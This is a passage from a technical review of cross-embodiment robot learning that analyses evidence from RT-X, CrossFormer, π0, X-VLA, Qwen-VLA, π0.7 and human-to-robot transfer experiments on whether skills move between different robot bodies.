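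Parameter count can't be the whole explanation, though. Ghosh and colleagues trained a 27-million-parameter network, smaller than RT-1-X, and tested it on the WidowX. The network succeeded in 43% of trials after training on Bridge alone, 60% with the RT-X data mixture, and 83% with a wider mixture of 25 datasets. Each condition had 40 trials, so the increase from 43% to 60% could be luck, but the increase to 83% is too large for that. Pooled data can therefore help a small network control a robot that has a large dataset of its own.

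How the network outputs actions may matter as much as its size. RT-1-X outputs binned actions, whereas Ghosh and colleagues used diffusion, which refines random numbers into a sequence of precise movements. When they switched their network to bins, its score fell from 83% to 18%, and the robot often missed its grasp. So a poor output format for such mixed data may explain part of what looks like a lack of capacity in RT-1-X.

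### Skills that only another robot had practised

In the most interesting test, at grade 2, the team gave the Google robot tasks with objects and skills that were missing from its own data but present in the WidowX recordings. They called these emergent skills. The 55-billion-parameter RT-2, trained on the Google robot's data and the web, succeeded 27.3% of the time. RT-2-X, the same network with the other arms' data added, succeeded 75.8% of the time.

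O'Neill and colleagues then removed the source of the skills, as a grade 2 test should. They retrained RT-2-X on everything except Bridge, and success fell to 42.8%. The arithmetic is

$$\underbrace{75.8-27.3}_{\text{total gain}}=48.5,\qquad \underbrace{75.8-42.8}_{\text{lost without Bridge}}=33.0,\qquad \underbrace{42.8-27.3}_{\text{still there}}=15.5 .$$

So about two thirds of the gain disappears with the WidowX data. (This isn't exactly the share that Bridge contributed. If another dataset taught some of the same skills, it would partly fill the gap when Bridge was gone.)

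The other 15.5 points may come from the remaining seven arms, some of which also put things into and onto other things. They may come from the greater variety of instructions and scenes. They may also be chance. The paper gives no trial counts or error bars for these results, but we can get a rough idea of the noise. A success rate $p$ measured over $n$ independent trials has a standard error of

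$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

If each version had 33 trials, which would fit the two main percentages (9 and 25 successes), the standard error of a difference between two versions would be about 11 or 12 points. The 33-point drop would be nearly three times that, and hard to attribute to chance. The 15.5-point difference would be only a little more than one standard error, but it would be convincing too with several times as many trials.

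The skills tested were much simpler than folding a shirt. The instructions included moving an apple between a can and a cup, moving a chip bag to the top right of the counter, and putting an orange into a pot rather than near it. The Google robot could already pick things up and set them down next to other things. *OpenVLA* notes, for example, that the robot's demonstrations include moving an apple near a plate but never onto one. The robot mostly lacked the link between a phrase such as "on top of" and the place to release the object.

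Less familiar movements probably transfer less easily. Ghosh and colleagues tested their small network on two skills that the WidowX had not practised, flipping a cup on its side and putting a block in a slot. The network succeeded in 1 of 20 trials. It had no vision-language model, so comparing it with RT-2-X isn't fair, but a 75.8% success rate on placing fruit doesn't show how well a new hand movement would transfer.

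The Bridge test also can't separate the effect of the WidowX's actions from the effect of the particular kitchens, objects, instructions and operators in Bridge, because removing the dataset removed all of them together. The test shows that something in those recordings helped the Google robot, and the actions are only one possibility. One could keep Bridge's images and instructions, but train the network to describe them without predicting the arm's movements. If the Google robot kept its new skills, the copied actions would not have been responsible. Recording the same tasks in the same kitchens on the Google robot would show how much less the data helps when it comes from a different body. *Physical AI* recommends controlling separately for task, object, scene, operator and period of data collection, but the RT-X team could hardly do this with datasets that other people had already recorded.

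### Size, image history and web pretraining

The team also retrained RT-2-X with one or more design choices changed. The table gives O'Neill and colleagues' results. The last column shows results from a different test, in which the Google robot had to handle unseen objects in front of unseen backgrounds and in unseen environments.

| Network | Image history | Training data | Emergent skills | Unseen objects and scenes |
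|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, 55B | None | Google robot and web | 27.3% | 62% |
| RT-2-X, 55B | None | All nine arms and web | 75.8% | 61% |
| RT-2-X, 55B | None | All except Bridge, and web | 42.8% | 54% |
| RT-2-X, 5B | 2 | All nine arms and web | 44.4% | 52% |
| RT-2-X, 5B | None | All nine arms and web | 14.5% | 30% |
| RT-2-X, 5B | 2 | Web first, then all nine arms | 48.7% | 47% |
| RT-2-X, 5B | 2 | All nine arms only, from scratch | 0% | 1% |

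Network size made a large difference. O'Neill and colleagues compare the large network's 75.8% with the small one's 44.4%, but only the small one had the advantage of a short image history. Without that history, the small network scored 14.5%. This was worse than the large RT-2, even though the small network had seen the WidowX do these tasks and RT-2 had not. Having the right demonstrations in the training data was therefore not enough.

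Image history raised the small network's score from 14.5% to 44.4%. One possible reason is that two successive images show how far the hand has just moved, which could help the network work out the speed and units of the robot it is controlling. This explanation can't be the only one, because image history helped almost as much with unseen objects and scenes, where the score rose from 30% to 52%.

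The network trained from scratch scored 0% on this test and 1% on the other, so it had hardly learned to control the Google robot, and there was nothing for transfer to improve. Five billion parameters are a lot to train from scratch on 350,000 recordings. I therefore wouldn't take the 0% as strong evidence that transfer between robots depends on knowledge from the web. The result does show that this large network needed web pretraining to be of any use. After that pretraining, continuing to mix in web data during robot training made little difference (44.4% with it and 48.7% without).

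RT-2 and RT-2-X scored about the same on unseen objects and scenes, at 62% and 61%. O'Neill and colleagues say they expected this, since RT-2's vision-language model already copes well with unfamiliar things. The flat result also strengthens the emergent-skills result. If the other arms' data had simply made the network better at seeing, scores should have gone up on both tests, but they went up only on the tasks that another robot had practised. The paper's closing discussion credits RT-2-X with roughly threefold "generalization improvements", but that figure is 75.8% divided by 27.3% and applies only to the emergent skills, not to unseen objects.

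### Later tests of the same models

*OpenVLA* retested both RT-X models in 2024 as baselines for its own policy. This created a conflict of interest, but every model had the same tasks and starting positions, and the paper reports the trial counts. In 170 trials per model on the WidowX, RT-1-X succeeded 18.5% of the time and RT-2-X 50.6%, with standard errors of about 3 points. In 60 trials per model on the Google robot, the success rates were 33.3% and 78.3%, with standard errors of 5 to 6 points.

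RT-2-X again scored higher than RT-1-X, but both scored lower than in the original Google robot tests, partly because most of the new tasks were harder by design. Even on five tasks of the kind the Google robot had trained on, RT-1-X succeeded in 8 of 25 trials and RT-2-X in 18. Success rates for these policies depend heavily on the exact table, lighting and camera position, so a figure such as 73% or 91% applies only to one set-up on one occasion.

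The retest also revealed a flaw in the training data. Every Bridge demonstration begins with a recorded action of all zeros, meaning "don't move". RT-2-X learned to copy this and often froze. The original WidowX tests got around the problem by always using the network's second most likely action. *OpenVLA* did the same but suggests that retraining on cleaned data would have worked better, so the WidowX scores probably understate what the network could have done. The freezing came from copying the demonstrations, since a reward for moving an eggplant would not have favored standing still.

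### No test on a new robot

O'Neill and colleagues state that they did not study generalization to new robots. They also acknowledge that their robots did not differ greatly in how they sense and move, and that they offer no rule for predicting when transfer will be positive. Each robot in the main tests had its own data in the training mixture, so the small-dataset results are grade 1 and the emergent skills are grade 2. The study has no results at grade 3 or 4.

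Summaries often omit these limits. Vuong and Sanketi announced that "models that generalize across embodiments are possible", which is true of robots in the training data but sounds like a claim about any robot. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied AI* (2024) reports that RT-1-X and RT-2-X both outperform their original versions, but doesn't mention the drop from 92% to 73%. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), another survey, credits the transfer to a mixture spanning 22 embodiments, then discusses whether a skill can move between humanoid and four-legged robots. The RT-X experiments used nine arms with a shared format for hand commands, so they provide little evidence about that kind of transfer.

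Ai, Christensen and Su (2026), two of whom also co-wrote the RT-X study, point out in *Intelligence Across Embodiments* that a robot's data from other tasks may already reveal how it senses and how it responds to commands. A policy can then combine that knowledge with another robot's experience of the missing task. The Google robot was in this position because it had a large dataset of its own, and the WidowX recordings only had to supply what was missing.

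The emergent-skills test is still a problem for the claim that only rewards transfer. A network trained by cloning did better on one arm because its data included another arm's demonstrations, from the Bridge dataset, and most of the improvement disappeared when the team removed those demonstrations. A defender of the claim can reply that both robots are single arms with simple grippers, or that the useful part of Bridge was its images and instructions. The study included no reward-based method, so we can't tell from it whether rewards transfer further than copied behavior.

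## How one network is built to control unlike robots

The RT-X arms could share one network because engineers had described every action with the same seven numbers. That format doesn't work for a two-armed robot with 14 joint commands or a four-legged robot with 12 leg joints. Robots also differ in how many cameras they have and how often they need a new command.

The networks that handle this variety are transformers. A transformer takes a list of vectors, called tokens, and repeatedly updates each one using the others. A token can represent a patch of an image, a set of joint angles or a symbol. The list can be any length, so an extra camera only adds tokens. Differences in joints and actions are harder to handle, because the layer that turns joint angles into a token has a fixed number of inputs, and the layer that turns a token into an action has a fixed number of outputs. The network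 also needs some way to identify which robot it is controlling.

### Padding every action to the same length

The simplest solution is to give every robot's action as many numbers as the longest action needs. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) does this with a policy trained on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations from seven robot configurations, plus the Open X-Embodiment data. Its largest robot needs 18 numbers to control two six-joint arms, two grippers, a mobile base and a torso that moves up and down, so every robot's action and list of joint positions has 18 numbers.

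When a single UR5e arm with two cameras clears a table, an image encoder turns each camera image into tokens, and the network ignores the empty slot for a third image. The instruction supplies more tokens. A linear layer turns the arm's seven joint and gripper readings, padded with eleven zeros, into one more token. A pretrained vision-language model with 3 billion parameters processes the images and the instruction, while a separate set of 300 million parameters, called the action expert, processes the joint and gripper readings and the actions.

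The action expert generates the next 50 actions together by flow matching, a relative of diffusion. It starts from a block of random numbers, 50 by 18, and shifts the whole block in ten small steps:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o), \qquad \delta = 0.1 .$$

Here $o$ is the observation and $v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction from the noise to the action. During training the network receives a blend of a demonstrated action $A$ and noise $\epsilon$, and learns to predict $A-\epsilon$. If the demonstrated value is 2 and the noise is −3, the correct prediction is 5, and ten steps of 0.5 lead from −3 to 2. The arm then uses only its own seven of the eighteen numbers. This is still behavioral cloning, because the only target is what the operator did.

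π0 uses the same weights for every robot. The observation contains no robot label, so the network has to identify the robot from images and joint readings, and what it has learned about each body must be spread through the shared weights. A new robot whose joint readings and actions each fit into 18 numbers needs no new network parts, only demonstrations and further training.

Black and colleagues compared a pretrained π0, fine-tuned on a new task, with the same architecture trained only on that task. The pretrained network was often better, sometimes by a factor of two. But its pretraining usually included other tasks on the same robot, and they did not report a version of π0 trained on one robot's data alone, so we can't tell how much the other robots' data contributed.

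Physical Intelligence made a more direct comparison with a baseline, OpenVLA, which did worse when trained on pooled data from different robots. *π0* (2024), the company's announcement of its policy, gives scores for clearing an easy table with the UR5e, where 1 means that every object ended up in the right bin. OpenVLA scored 0 after training on the pooled data and 0.34 after training on the UR5e data alone. π0 scored 0.97. OpenVLA can't predict several actions at once, which makes it harder to use on fast robots, and the pooled version presumably spent much less of its training on the UR5e. π0 therefore worked well with a data mixture on which OpenVLA failed, but its high score doesn't show that the other robots' data helped.

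Physical Intelligence has since replaced π0 with π0.5 (2025) and π0.7 (2026).

### Separate inputs and outputs around a shared trunk

Other designs from 2024 give different robots their own input or output layers and share the large middle part of the network, the trunk. HPT puts the separate layers at the input. *X-VLA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes them as converting each robot's observations into a common form before the trunk processes them. Octo, the small policy that Ghosh and colleagues tested on the WidowX, was pretrained only on single arms, but users could fine-tune it for robots with other sensors and action formats.

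Doshi, Walke and colleagues (2024) took the idea furthest with CrossFormer, a 130-million-parameter network described in *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning*. They trained it on 900,000 recordings from 20 kinds of robot, including single arms, two-armed robots, wheeled robots and a quadruped.

ALOHA is a two-armed robot with an overhead camera and a camera on each wrist. Its overhead image goes through the same encoder as a single arm's view of its table, while the wrist images go through encoders of their own. A linear layer turns the joint angles into a token. These tokens are followed by 100 blank ones, called readout tokens, which the trunk fills in using the rest of the list. An output layer for two-armed robots, called a head, then converts each readout token into 14 joint positions, so one pass produces 1,400 numbers, or five seconds of movement. Other heads output seven numbers for the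 hand of a single arm, a point on the floor for wheeled robots, and 12 joint positions for the quadruped. Each kind of readout token has a fixed place in the list, which the trunk uses to determine what kind of action to produce.

It would be natural to assume that the knowledge of each body sits in its head, but the heads are too small for that. Each is a single linear layer applied to a token of 512 numbers, so the four heads together have

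$$512 \times (7 + 2 + 14 + 12) = 17{,}920$$

weights, or about 0.014% of the network. The quadruped's share is about 6,000, and a linear layer of that size can't work out how to walk. The trunk must already have computed nearly everything about what the legs should do. Most of the body-specific knowledge therefore sits in weights that all the robots nominally share.

A new robot with a familiar kind of camera and action can use the existing layers. Any other robot needs a new, untrained head and demonstrations to train it on. Policies newer than CrossFormer still use this design. Zheng and colleagues count Nvidia's GR00T N1 (2025) among the larger policies with separate heads, and *X-DiffVLA* (2026) still describes a new head for each new body as the usual requirement.

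### CrossFormer against single-robot policies

To test whether pooling data helped, Doshi and colleagues trained a separate network for each target robot, using only the data relevant to that robot. These networks had the same architecture as CrossFormer but were smaller, to prevent overfitting. CrossFormer averaged 73%, compared with 67% for the single-robot networks. The table shows the averages for each robot, calculated from the task results in the paper.

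| Robot | Trials per network | Target data only | All robots' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX (single arm) | 48 | 42% | 40% |
| Franka (single arm) | 39 | 54% | 54% |
| ALOHA (two arms) | 20 | 50% | 70% |
| LoCoBot (wheeled) | 6 | 92% | 93% |
| Tello (quadcopter) | 3 | 68% | 82% |
| Go1 (quadruped) | 25 minutes of walking | 100% | 100% |

The figures for the arms are success rates. Those for the LoCoBot and the Tello are the share of the route completed, and those for the Go1 are scores relative to the demonstrator's.

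Nearly all of the six-point difference comes from ALOHA and the quadcopter. On ALOHA, CrossFormer succeeded 14 times and the single-robot network 10 times, a gain of 20 points with a standard error of about 15, so it could easily be luck. The quadcopter's gain comes from only three flights per network. Across all trials on arms, CrossFormer succeeded in 54 of 107 and the single-robot networks in 51. So CrossFormer matches single-robot policies, but there is no good evidence that it outperforms them. Doshi and colleagues write that their results "do not yet show significant positive transfer across embodiments".

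The CrossFormer paper reports an average of 73% for CrossFormer and 51% for the best earlier method on each robot, but the 51% leaves out the quadruped because no suitable earlier method existed. Without the quadruped, CrossFormer averages 68%, which narrows the gap from 22 points to 17. The earlier methods also used different architectures, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of pooling.

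The network flew a quadcopter even though the training data included none. Separate software held the quadcopter's height constant, so the network only had to supply points to move toward, as it does for a wheeled robot. The comparison network, trained only on ground-navigation data, also flew the quadcopter and completed 68% of the route, so flight did not require training data from robot arms or legged robots.

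An earlier policy offers some evidence of transfer between very different robots. In *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation*, Yang, Glossop and colleagues (2024) found that adding navigation data made an arm with a wrist camera more robust and more successful. They had aligned the two action formats manually, using the fact that cameras on a moving hand and a moving base produce similar images. Doshi, Walke and colleagues credit this on their *CrossFormer* project page as the first positive transfer from navigation to manipulation.

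CrossFormer, which does not align different robots' observations or actions, scored about three times as high as Yang and colleagues' policy on their shared tests. This does not establish that separate formats give better control while a common format encourages robots to share skills, because the two policies also differ in size, data and use of cameras. On the WidowX, for instance, Yang and colleagues' policy scored zero, possibly because it takes only one camera view at a time and had learned too little from the third-person view used in the test.

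### A learned prompt for each data source

X-VLA, the policy that Zheng and colleagues built, has 0.9 billion parameters and identifies the robot with a soft prompt. This is a set of vectors that nobody writes. The vectors start out random, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network. With flow matching, the loss is

$$L(\theta, p_1, \dots, p_H) = \sum_{e=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,A)\sim D_e}\left\| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o, \ell, p_e) - (A-\epsilon)\right\|^2 ,$$

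where $\ell$ is the instruction and $p_e$ is the prompt for data source $e$. Every source changes the shared weights $\theta$, but only source $e$ changes $p_e$.

When the network controls a UR5 arm, one encoder processes the main camera image together with the instruction, and another processes the wrist image. A linear layer processes the arm's current state and the noisy actions. The network combines the resulting tokens with the UR5's prompt, and a standard transformer turns the noisy actions into 30 hand poses that cover the next four seconds.

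The hand poses already have a common format, so the prompts don't have to translate between different sets of joints. They can account for other differences between the sources, such as camera positions or a lab's choice of tasks. Zheng and colleagues plotted the prompts and found clusters that matched the hardware. The prompts for two Franka setups, which differed only in which camera was the main one, were mixed. The prompts may well reflect hardware, but both Franka setups came from the same dataset, so they had much more in common than the robot arm.

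X-VLA also compared soft prompts with separate heads, HPT-style input layers and written hardware descriptions in the same basic network, using training curves rather than robot trials. Soft prompts gave the most stable training, while the HPT-style layers tended to disrupt what the vision-language model had already learned.

The success rates come from a simulated WidowX, an arm missing from X-VLA's pretraining data. An early version of the network scored 39.6% when it trained only on WidowX data. When it was pretrained on the other robots first, it scored only 25.0%, a negative transfer of almost 15 points. Zheng and colleagues then put all actions in the common hand format, replaced jittery motions with smoother targets, and balanced the sampling between datasets. The score rose to 50.0%. Soft prompts later added 9 points, and the finished network reached 95.8%.

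Several of these steps improved the network itself, and there is no score for the finished network without pretraining, so the other robots' contribution to the 95.8% is unknown. *LAP* (2026) divides cross-embodiment methods into those that use a hand-made common format and those that condition the network on the robot, and puts X-VLA in the second group. X-VLA does both, and the data preparation that included the common format raised the score more than the prompts did.

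For a new robot, engineers first train a new prompt with everything else frozen, then train the prompt and the network together. Zheng and colleagues also tried training only 9 million parameters, about 1% of the network. On LIBERO, which simulates a Franka arm that the pretraining data covered, this scored 93%, compared with 98% for full training. On the unfamiliar WidowX, it scored 54%, compared with 96%. The two benchmarks differ in more than the arm, but the results suggest that a new body requires changes throughout the shared weights, not just a new prompt. Reusing the UR5's prompt for the WidowX sped up early training but limited the final success rate.

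### A written description of the robot

*Qwen-VLA* (Wang, Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the network a description of the robot in ordinary words. A sentence before each instruction names the robot and states whether it has one arm or two, and whether it has a waist or a mobile base. Further text states how many commands the robot accepts per second and how many actions the network should predict.

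For a WidowX, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model processes this text along with the task and the images. An action expert with 1.15 billion parameters then uses flow matching to produce a padded block of numbers, much as in π0. The robot's values come first in the block, and a mask excludes the padding from the loss. By default, the network receives no joint angles. Adding them raised success on a two-armed benchmark by at most 1.3 points, probably because the cameras already show the arms.

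*Qwen-VLA* keeps the kind of action each dataset uses, such as hand movements for the WidowX and joint positions for the AgiBot humanoid. The published template has no field for the kind of action. The Franka recordings include both kinds, so the robot's name or some other cue would have to indicate which applies.

All the robots share all of the weights, and the sentence identifies which robot the network is controlling. The word "WidowX" doesn't specify arm lengths or motor strengths. It is a label for behavior the network learned from WidowX recordings, so the body-specific knowledge is again in the shared weights. For a robot with an unfamiliar name, the sentence would provide little useful information beyond the number of arms and the command rate. In principle a new robot needs only a new sentence, but the developers still fine-tuned on new demonstrations for their main tests on a real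 ALOHA.

The developers also compared pooled and single-robot training. On the simulated WidowX, the network scored 62.8% after training on that arm's data alone and 63.0% after training on several robots together. On a humanoid kitchen benchmark, the scores were 53.4% and 53.2%. When the developers replaced π0's padded format with separate input and output layers for each robot, this network's results changed by about one percentage point at most.

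Pretraining made a much larger difference on the real ALOHA, where it raised average success from 48.5% to 83.6%. In the same test, π0.5 scored 71.6% and GR00T N1.6 28.6%. The gain from pretraining can't be attributed specifically to data from other robots, because the pretraining data also included ALOHA recordings, human video, navigation and ordinary images with text.

The developers then compared the one network with specialist models that other groups had tuned for each benchmark. After its imitation stages but before a final round of reinforcement learning, the network scored 97.8% on LIBERO, against 98.6% for the best specialist in the comparison. It scored 56.0% against 58.3% on the humanoid kitchen tasks, and 70.8% against 64.6% on the simulated WidowX. The comparison leaves out X-VLA, whose reported score on the WidowX benchmark was 95.8% after full fine-tuning.

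### Why matching specialists does not show transfer

CrossFormer and Qwen-VLA each performed about as well when trained on pooled data from several robots as when trained on data from one. Matching single-robot training is still an achievement, since RT-1-X lost 19 points on the Google robot when it was also trained on other arms. It shows that one network can learn many behaviors without the data for one robot worsening its control of another.

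But a network could also achieve this as a set of single-robot clones with a switch:

$$\pi(a \mid o, e) = \begin{cases}\pi_A(a \mid o) & \text{if } e = A\\ \pi_B(a \mid o) & \text{if } e = B.\end{cases}$$

A large trunk can learn to switch between separate policies for each robot, even though all the robots nominally share its weights. A robot-specific prompt or readout token makes this switch easy to learn. If the network does this, deleting robot A's recordings and retraining would not change robot B's behavior, so robot B's success would be no evidence against the claim that only rewards transfer.

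A difference of zero doesn't prove that the network works this way, because help and interference can cancel out. On the WidowX, CrossFormer put the mushroom in the pot in 3 of 12 trials, while the single-robot network never did. CrossFormer put the carrot on the plate in 4 of 12 trials, compared with 8 for the single-robot network. These differences may be chance, but averaging the two tasks would hide them even if they were real. On the quadruped, both networks already walked as well as the demonstrator, which left no room for improvement.

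Transfer is easier to detect when robot B has little data of its own. If the laundry had 50 shirt demonstrations for robot B instead of several thousand, a network with a switch would do badly, and one that used what it learned from robot A would do better. A grade 2 test gives robot B no shirt demonstrations.

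## Moving a learned task to a robot that never practised it

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence published a result that closely matches the laundry example. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that folded T-shirts with two heavy industrial arms, although the company had recorded no laundry folding on those arms. Most of the folding demonstrations came from a smaller, lighter robot.

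### The inputs to π0.7

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters and, like π0, combines a pretrained vision-language model with an action expert that produces 50 actions at a time. The network receives up to four camera views with a few seconds of history, the robot's joint angles, and a prompt. Earlier versions had only a short description of the task in the prompt. The prompt for π0.7 can contain:

- an instruction, such as "peel vegetables"
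- a subtask, such as "pick up the peeler"
- subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later
- episode metadata, meaning labels for the length of the recording, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake
- the control mode, which is either joint commands or end-effector commands.

During training, each recording has metadata describing how well it went. A clumsy attempt might carry a quality label of 2, so the network can learn from it without learning to be clumsy by default. When the robot runs, the developers always set the quality to 5 and the mistake label to "false", and they request a speed faster than most recordings of the task. The training data also include runs by earlier policies, some of which the company had improved with reinforcement learning, so π0.7 did not learn only by copying people.

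A separate model with 14 billion parameters generates the subgoal images and replaces them whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. Only a quarter of the training examples include these images, and the developers also randomly leave out most other parts of the prompt. The policy can therefore run with or without the images, so the developers can measure how much the images help.

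### What the heavy arms had already done

The target robot is a pair of UR5e arms with two-jaw grippers. The arms are longer and much heavier than those of the small robot, and they stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. They also accept 20 commands per second instead of 50, so a block of 50 actions lasts 2.5 seconds rather than one.

The policy's training data already included the pair of UR5e arms that folded laundry, although Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes the result as "a new robot" folding laundry. The same announcement calls the pair one of the most underrepresented robots in the training set, and Ai and colleagues name two tasks that operators had recorded on it: putting a pouch into a backpack and nesting plastic food containers. Because the training data included this robot but no examples of it folding, the result is grade 2 evidence.

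Those other recordings matter because the policy controlled the arms with joint commands. In the cloth-sweeping experiment with the UR5 and the Franka, a fitted adapter and the arm's controller compensated for most of the difference between the robots. Here the controller only moved each joint toward the angle that the policy output. Joint angles copied from the small robot would have put the UR5e's grippers in the wrong places, so the policy had to produce angles that suited the longer arms. It could have learned to do this, but not to fold a shirt, from the backpack and container recordings.

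Ai and colleagues also compared joint commands with hand commands on transfer tasks, using earlier versions of the policy, and found no clear advantage for hand commands. This result is easier to explain if a network with plenty of data from a robot can learn that robot's geometry itself than if transfer depends mainly on inverse kinematics.

### From setting tables to folding shirts

The folding test was the hardest in a series. The table lists the robots that supplied the demonstrations for each task and the robot that then attempted it.

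| Task | Source robot | Target robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types | Small two-armed robot | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack, nesting containers | Two UR5e arms | Small two-armed robot | π0.5 did very poorly, π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
| Putting two shirts in a grocery bag | Small two-armed robot | One UR5e arm | π0.7 did much better than earlier versions |
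| Folding towels and T-shirts | Small two-armed robot | Two UR5e arms | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with subgoal images |

Folding T-shirts, π0.7 with subgoal images earned 85.6% of the available points and succeeded in 80% of trials. Each trial was worth six points, and only a full score counted as a success. The robot earned one point for each of three folds whose edge landed within five inches of the intended line, and up to three more for the quality of the finished shape. The shirt started flat on the table, so the robot didn't have to pull it from a pile and spread it out, as it would in a real laundry.

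The newer policy is better at these tasks than π0.5 and π0.6, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the small robot's data because the versions also differ in their prompts and training data. O'Neill and colleagues retrained RT-2-X without the WidowX recordings, but Ai and colleagues don't report training the newer policy without the small robot's folding recordings.

They did run other ablations, retraining the policy with one ingredient removed. Removing the metadata or the runs by earlier policies made π0.7 worse at tasks its robots had already practised. Removing the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on short unfamiliar tasks more than removing a random 20%. These results suggest that the policy makes good use of varied data, but we can't tell from them where the UR5e's folding came from.

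The small robot is the obvious source of the folding skill, since it supplied most of the folding data, but the training mixture also included videos of people, public robot datasets, and images from the web. This uncertainty does little to support the claim that only rewards transfer, because it's hard to believe that a policy could make three well-aligned folds without any examples of folding, and examples from people would also be behavior from another body. The subgoal images are a bigger complication, because they show the policy what the next stage should look like. The policy could still fold without them, but did worse.

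### The comparison with human operators

To judge how difficult the UR5e pair was to use, Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold shirts with it by remote control. The operators had spent an average of 375 hours operating the company's robots and had often used the small robot, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up, starting from the same flat shirt and under the same time limit as the policy.

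The operators earned 90.9% of the points and succeeded in 80.6% of trials. That success rate fits 25 successes in 31 trials, but no whole number of successes in exactly 30. The paper doesn't state how many trials the policy had. If it also had about 30, the standard error is about 7 points for each success rate and about 10 for the difference between them. The results are therefore compatible with equal skill or with a difference of 15 points in either direction.

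The average scores reveal a difference that the success rates hide. Since a success earns every point, the remaining points must come from failed trials. If $s$ is the success rate and $f$ the average share of points earned in a failure, then

$$\text{average score} = s + (1-s)f .$$

For the policy, this gives $f = (0.856-0.80)/0.20 = 0.28$, or about 1.7 points out of 6. For the operators, it gives about 0.53, or 3.2 points. The policy succeeded about as often as the operators, but when it failed, it had usually folded much less of the shirt.

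The comparison helps in judging how hard the robot is to operate. People already know how to fold shirts, so their failures come mostly from having to steer heavy arms with imprecise grippers. It can't replace the missing control, though, because human scores can't be used to tell which recordings taught the policy to fold. The operators could also learn from their first attempt before making the other two.

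### Movements that differed from the demonstrations

On the small robot, operators often tilted the gripper and pressed the fabric against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 grasped the shirt from straight above, which suits how those arms are mounted. To bag shirts with the small robot, operators held the bag open with one arm and put the shirt inside with the other. A single UR5e arm, which can reach higher, picked up each shirt and placed it in the bag.

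Ai and colleagues describe these as new strategies that emerged from the training. They show at least that the policy didn't replay the small robot's movements. But the single arm couldn't have held the bag open, so the robot's body forced part of that change. The vertical grasp may also have been common in the UR5e's own recordings of other tasks. If so, the policy combined a familiar grasp on one robot with a sequence of folds from another, which would still be task transfer of the kind *Intelligence Across Embodiments* describes. Counting vertical grasps in the UR5e's training data would show how much of the strategy was new.

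Ai and colleagues report that, across their experiments, success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data, but 60% to 80% for unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot.

### Human hands as another embodiment

An earlier experiment from Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech had better controls and a more unusual source of demonstrations. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) treated human demonstrations as data from one more kind of robot.

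The researchers asked people to do household tasks while wearing a camera on the head and smaller cameras on the wrists. Software tracked the movement of the head camera and the positions of 17 points on each hand. The researchers used the points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger to calculate a single position and orientation for each hand. They could then describe the hand's motion relative to its pose at the start of each block of actions, in nearly the same format as a robot gripper's. They left out the opening and closing of the hand, which is hard to measure on video, so the policy had to learn when to grip from robot data alone.

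The team fine-tuned π0.5 on an even mixture of these human recordings and robot recordings of the most similar familiar task. They used the same imitation objectives for both kinds of data, with no extra term to make the two look alike. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same pretrained policy on the robot recordings only. They collected just 14 hours of human data for all four tasks.

| Task | Shown only by people | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
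|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by color | 57% | 78% |

The figures for the spice rack and dresser are success rates. Those for the table measure how many objects the robot put in the right place, and those for the eggs measure how accurately it sorted them. Kareer and colleagues ran 20 to 40 trials per experiment, so the spice-rack gain is roughly three to four standard errors and hard to attribute to luck. The dresser gain is only about two standard errors, which would be weak evidence on its own.

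The egg task is the clearest example of grade 2 transfer. The robot had often put eggs into cartons, but nobody had shown it how to sort them. Its score of 57% without human data is close to the 50% we would expect if it ignored color. After training on human sorting, it put many more eggs in the correct carton. No controller can remove the physical differences between a human hand and a two-jaw gripper, so someone who claims that only rewards transfer can't easily object that the bodies were too alike. However, the robot learned something modest. It already knew how to pick up and place an egg, and the people showed it which carton to choose. The RT-2-X test with fruit and pots had the same limitation.

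### How pretraining changed the benefit of human data

Kareer and colleagues repeated the comparison with six starting models. One was a vision-language model with no robot training. Four others had been trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the company's combinations of scenes and tasks for the target robot, which uses lightweight ARX arms. The last had also been trained on data from many other kinds of robot. From each model, the researchers trained one policy with the human recordings and one without.

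The human recordings didn't help without robot pretraining, or when pretraining covered only 25% of the combinations. On the dresser task, they may even have hurt performance when pretraining was less varied. They produced clear gains when pretraining covered 75% or 100% of the combinations, and data from the other robots increased those gains further.

This result is informative because it compares policies trained with and without human data. More pretraining should improve a policy even if human data contribute nothing, so a rising score alone would not show more transfer. On the egg task, the robot-only policy soon stopped improving as pretraining became more varied, while the policy with human data kept improving. The extra gain must therefore come from combining broad pretraining with human demonstrations. We can't tell how much depends on the variety of the pretraining data and how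 much on its quantity, since a dataset with fewer combinations of scenes and tasks would normally also be smaller.

The researchers also plotted the network's internal representations of human and robot recordings. The two groups were separate when pretraining was limited and overlapped more as pretraining became broader. This fits the idea that the network had begun to represent a task the same way for both bodies. It doesn't prove that the overlap caused the transfer, because broader pretraining may have produced both.

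These results also make failed experiments harder to interpret. If an experimenter had tried only the 25% starting point, human demonstrations would have seemed useless for training a robot. Yet the same demonstrations helped after broader training, with the same people, robot and tasks.

### Human data compared with robot data

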